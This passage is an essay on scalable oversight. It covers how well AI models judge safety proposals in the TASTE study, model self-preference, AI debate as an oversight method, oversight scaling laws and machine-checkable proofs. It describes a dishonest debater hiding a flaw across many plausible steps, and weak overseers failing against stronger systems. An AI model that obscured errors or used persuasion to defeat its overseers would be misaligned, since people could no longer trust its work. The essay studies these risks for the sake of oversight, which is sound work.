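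The effort needed to check a claim varies greatly between tasks, though, and so does the strength of the third premise. A program can check a million-line proof, but nobody can quickly check a forecast about how future AI systems will behave.

### Can models tell which safety proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They then tested whether 19 models could predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

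| Judge | All pairs (92) | Different questions (74) | Same question, shown to the model (18) | Same question, hidden (18) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |
| Other safety researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | |

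(Percentage agreement with the chosen researcher, from Baig and colleagues. The second column of figures gives the models' results when they could see the questions.)

The best model, Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experts. This is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best score would average just under 60 per cent. The 19 models' scores averaged 52 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and guessing would produce about the same spread. This calculation is rough because the models are not independent and many pairs share a proposal.

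One better sign that Fable 5 has some ability is that its accuracy rose as it used more reasoning. It rose from 48 to 60 per cent in one test and from 46 to 58 per cent in another, where the model scored one proposal at a time. Both tests used the same pairs, however, so neither fully confirms the other.

Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models Baig and colleagues tested, scored 51 per cent, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56. All three GPT-5.6 models scored 48. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be luck, but the scores give little sign that models' progress in mathematics and programming has improved their judgment of safety proposals.

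The human figure should also be read with caution, because it compares the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from researchers outside that discussion, on pairs selected because the choice seemed clear. Before discussion, and on pairs not selected for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. Without those proposals, the human estimate falls to about 70 per cent and Fable 5's best result is 62 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to about 8.

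A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 apparently wrote little reasoning and had no web search. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of quick judgments than of how well a careful judge could do.

### Why the judges did badly

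Baig and colleagues found two problems with how models judged the proposals, but they do not identify persuasive writing as the cause of the models' errors. Some models changed their answers when the proposals swapped places, by an average of 25 percentage points for the worst model. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to. When two proposals answered the same question, 42 per cent of the models' justifications rested mainly on this, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

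This error resembles that of the résumé tools that rewarded a close match with the job advertisement. It is a mistake about which parts of the content matter, and it could occur even if both texts were equally plain.

TASTE is also a poor test of persuasion because one model wrote and polished every proposal, so the prose probably varied much less than it would among human authors or models trained to win a judge's approval. If judges perform this badly when the writing is fairly uniform, their main problem is recognising substance. Ji and colleagues found a similar result with research ideas.

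The way the proposals were selected may have made TASTE harder than judging randomly chosen drafts. For each question, Opus 4.6 drafted about 80 proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI graders, reduced these to three. The remaining proposals had therefore already scored well with AI graders, and selection had probably removed many of the weaknesses that a model can detect. This is realistic for scalable oversight, where a judge would often see only work that had passed a similar judge.

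Another result hints that framing plays a role. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to complete. The models' views on importance correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own overall preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Their views on novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and hardly at all with the models' own. So the models could recognise something the experts valued but gave it little weight.

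Proposals usually include a case for their own importance, and repeating that case might lead a judge to overrate the proposal. Nobody has tested this by rewriting the TASTE proposals to claim less importance while keeping the experiments the same.

### Preferring their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is worrying for oversight because the tasks were realistic and people had graded the work by hand.

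This still doesn't show that persuasive writing raised the models' ratings. A model may favor its own style, or the style of AI writing in general. It may also miss its own mistakes, because whatever caused them also keeps it from detecting them when it rereads the work. A model that mistakes a faulty set-up for a discovery will presumably rate a report of that discovery highly, even if the prose is dull. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the human work in the model's style without changing its content, and by having each model judge equally faulty work from another model.

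Using a more capable model as the judge may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the more advanced ones showed no less of it, and sometimes more. Such results need the control that Roytburg and colleagues used to account for judges that can't do the task.

### The case for debate

The argument from selection to oversight mostly concerns one model trying to convince one judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei instead proposed having two models defend opposing answers before a judge that knows less than they do, with training rewarding the model the judge picks. Each model controls its own presentation but not its opponent's, and gains by exposing the other's errors. Irving and his colleagues hoped that defending a lie in such a debate would be harder than refuting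 one.

A simple model shows why persuasive debaters can help the judge. Suppose an argument convinces the judge with probability a, whether it is right or wrong. With no opponent, the judge accepts right and wrong arguments equally often, so its verdict is worthless. Now add an opponent. If the argument is wrong, the opponent finds the flaw and convinces the judge of it with probability d. If the argument is right, the opponent convinces the judge of an invented flaw with probability f. The judge then accepts right arguments more often than wrong ones by

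a(1 − f) − a(1 − d) = a(d − f)

With a = 0.9, d = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the judge accepts 72 per cent of right arguments and 36 per cent of wrong ones. If both kinds of argument become more convincing, a rises and the gap between these rates grows slightly. The opponent's skill matters more: better debaters will raise d by finding more real flaws, but they may also raise f by inventing more convincing false ones. Debate helps as long as real flaws remain easier to demonstrate than invented ones.

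Debates between AI models can help judges find the correct answer under favourable conditions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. Model judges answered 76 per cent of questions correctly after a debate and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without any help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

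More persuasive models seem to make judges more accurate only when an opponent can answer them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but there was no such relationship for the models that argued alone.

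Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy by less than earlier studies had found.

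### Newer results and harder questions

Later research has moved towards questions on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to one AI adviser or watching two argue. Judgments were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate after a debate. Debate also helped people who started with sceptical views, though less than it helped others. This is encouraging because models can also rate an argument by whether they already agree with it. But these claims have well-documented answers, unlike most research proposals.

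In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it supervises grows. They had models of different strengths play four games that pitted an overseer against a system trying to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. From the fitted results, they estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the system would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate, and at most 14 per cent of the time in the other three games. Such an overseer can't be the only safeguard, because it would fail about half the time even in debate.

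The experiments also give both sides similar debaters. In the simulated legal appeals, where debaters differed in ability, the stronger one usually won whichever side it was assigned. A developer can avoid much of this by having copies of the same model argue against each other, but copies are also likely to miss the same errors. If neither debater notices that a proposal lacks a control group, neither will point it out to the judge.

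A deeper objection is that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps and hide the error so well that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In the simple model, d then falls towards zero even though the flaw is real. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one model splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to locate the error. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion, and real research arguments may not meet it.

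*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest: the model has become good at debating, success at debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the setting tolerates some mistakes. The experiments on stories are mainly relevant to the second claim, and they involve short questions with known answers.

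In TASTE, human researchers discussed research proposals with a partner. Their strongly confident judgments agreed with those of outside researchers 59 per cent of the time before discussion and 68 per cent after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent, so exchanging arguments seems to have added something that pooling opinions did not. These figures come from small samples of 44 to 70 pairs.

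Discussion probably helped most with the 17 per cent of disagreements in which one researcher had misread the proposal, since the other could point to the relevant sentence. Quoting the proposal cannot settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. A version of TASTE in which two models argued before the judge would be a useful next test, particularly if it compared a debate with one model arguing alone.

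### Where a machine can check the substance

Some work doesn't need a persuasive defence because a program can check it. In a formal proof, every step is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before, regardless of how well any accompanying prose is written. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about the equations of particle physics while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

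People still have to check that the formal statement matches the informal claim. A model's proof could establish a weaker theorem than the one described, and the program would accept it. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts have much less to read.

Measured experiments offer a looser check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether the trained models behaved better without losing much general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and worked on a benchmark the agents had not used during their search.

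Only the results counted here, so a persuasive proposal didn't help. The agents didn't need good judgment about which idea to try either, because they could try many and keep what worked. This helps explain how models could beat experienced researchers at fixing alignment failures while the best judge in TASTE barely beat guessing. Epoch's staff also saw models do better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

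The check depends on the quality of the benchmark. A training method might reduce sycophancy on the test questions but not elsewhere, which is why the additional benchmark matters. When a language model grades the benchmark answers, their presentation can also affect the scores. The study's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, limits the claim to failures that people already know how to describe and measure.

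A safety case usually combines claims that can be checked with claims that have to be argued. An assessor can rerun a test that found deception in 1 per cent of conversations, and a program can count the results. But people can still disagree about whether the test conversations resemble those in which deception would do the most harm, and a well-written safety case can make that resemblance seem as certain as the test result.
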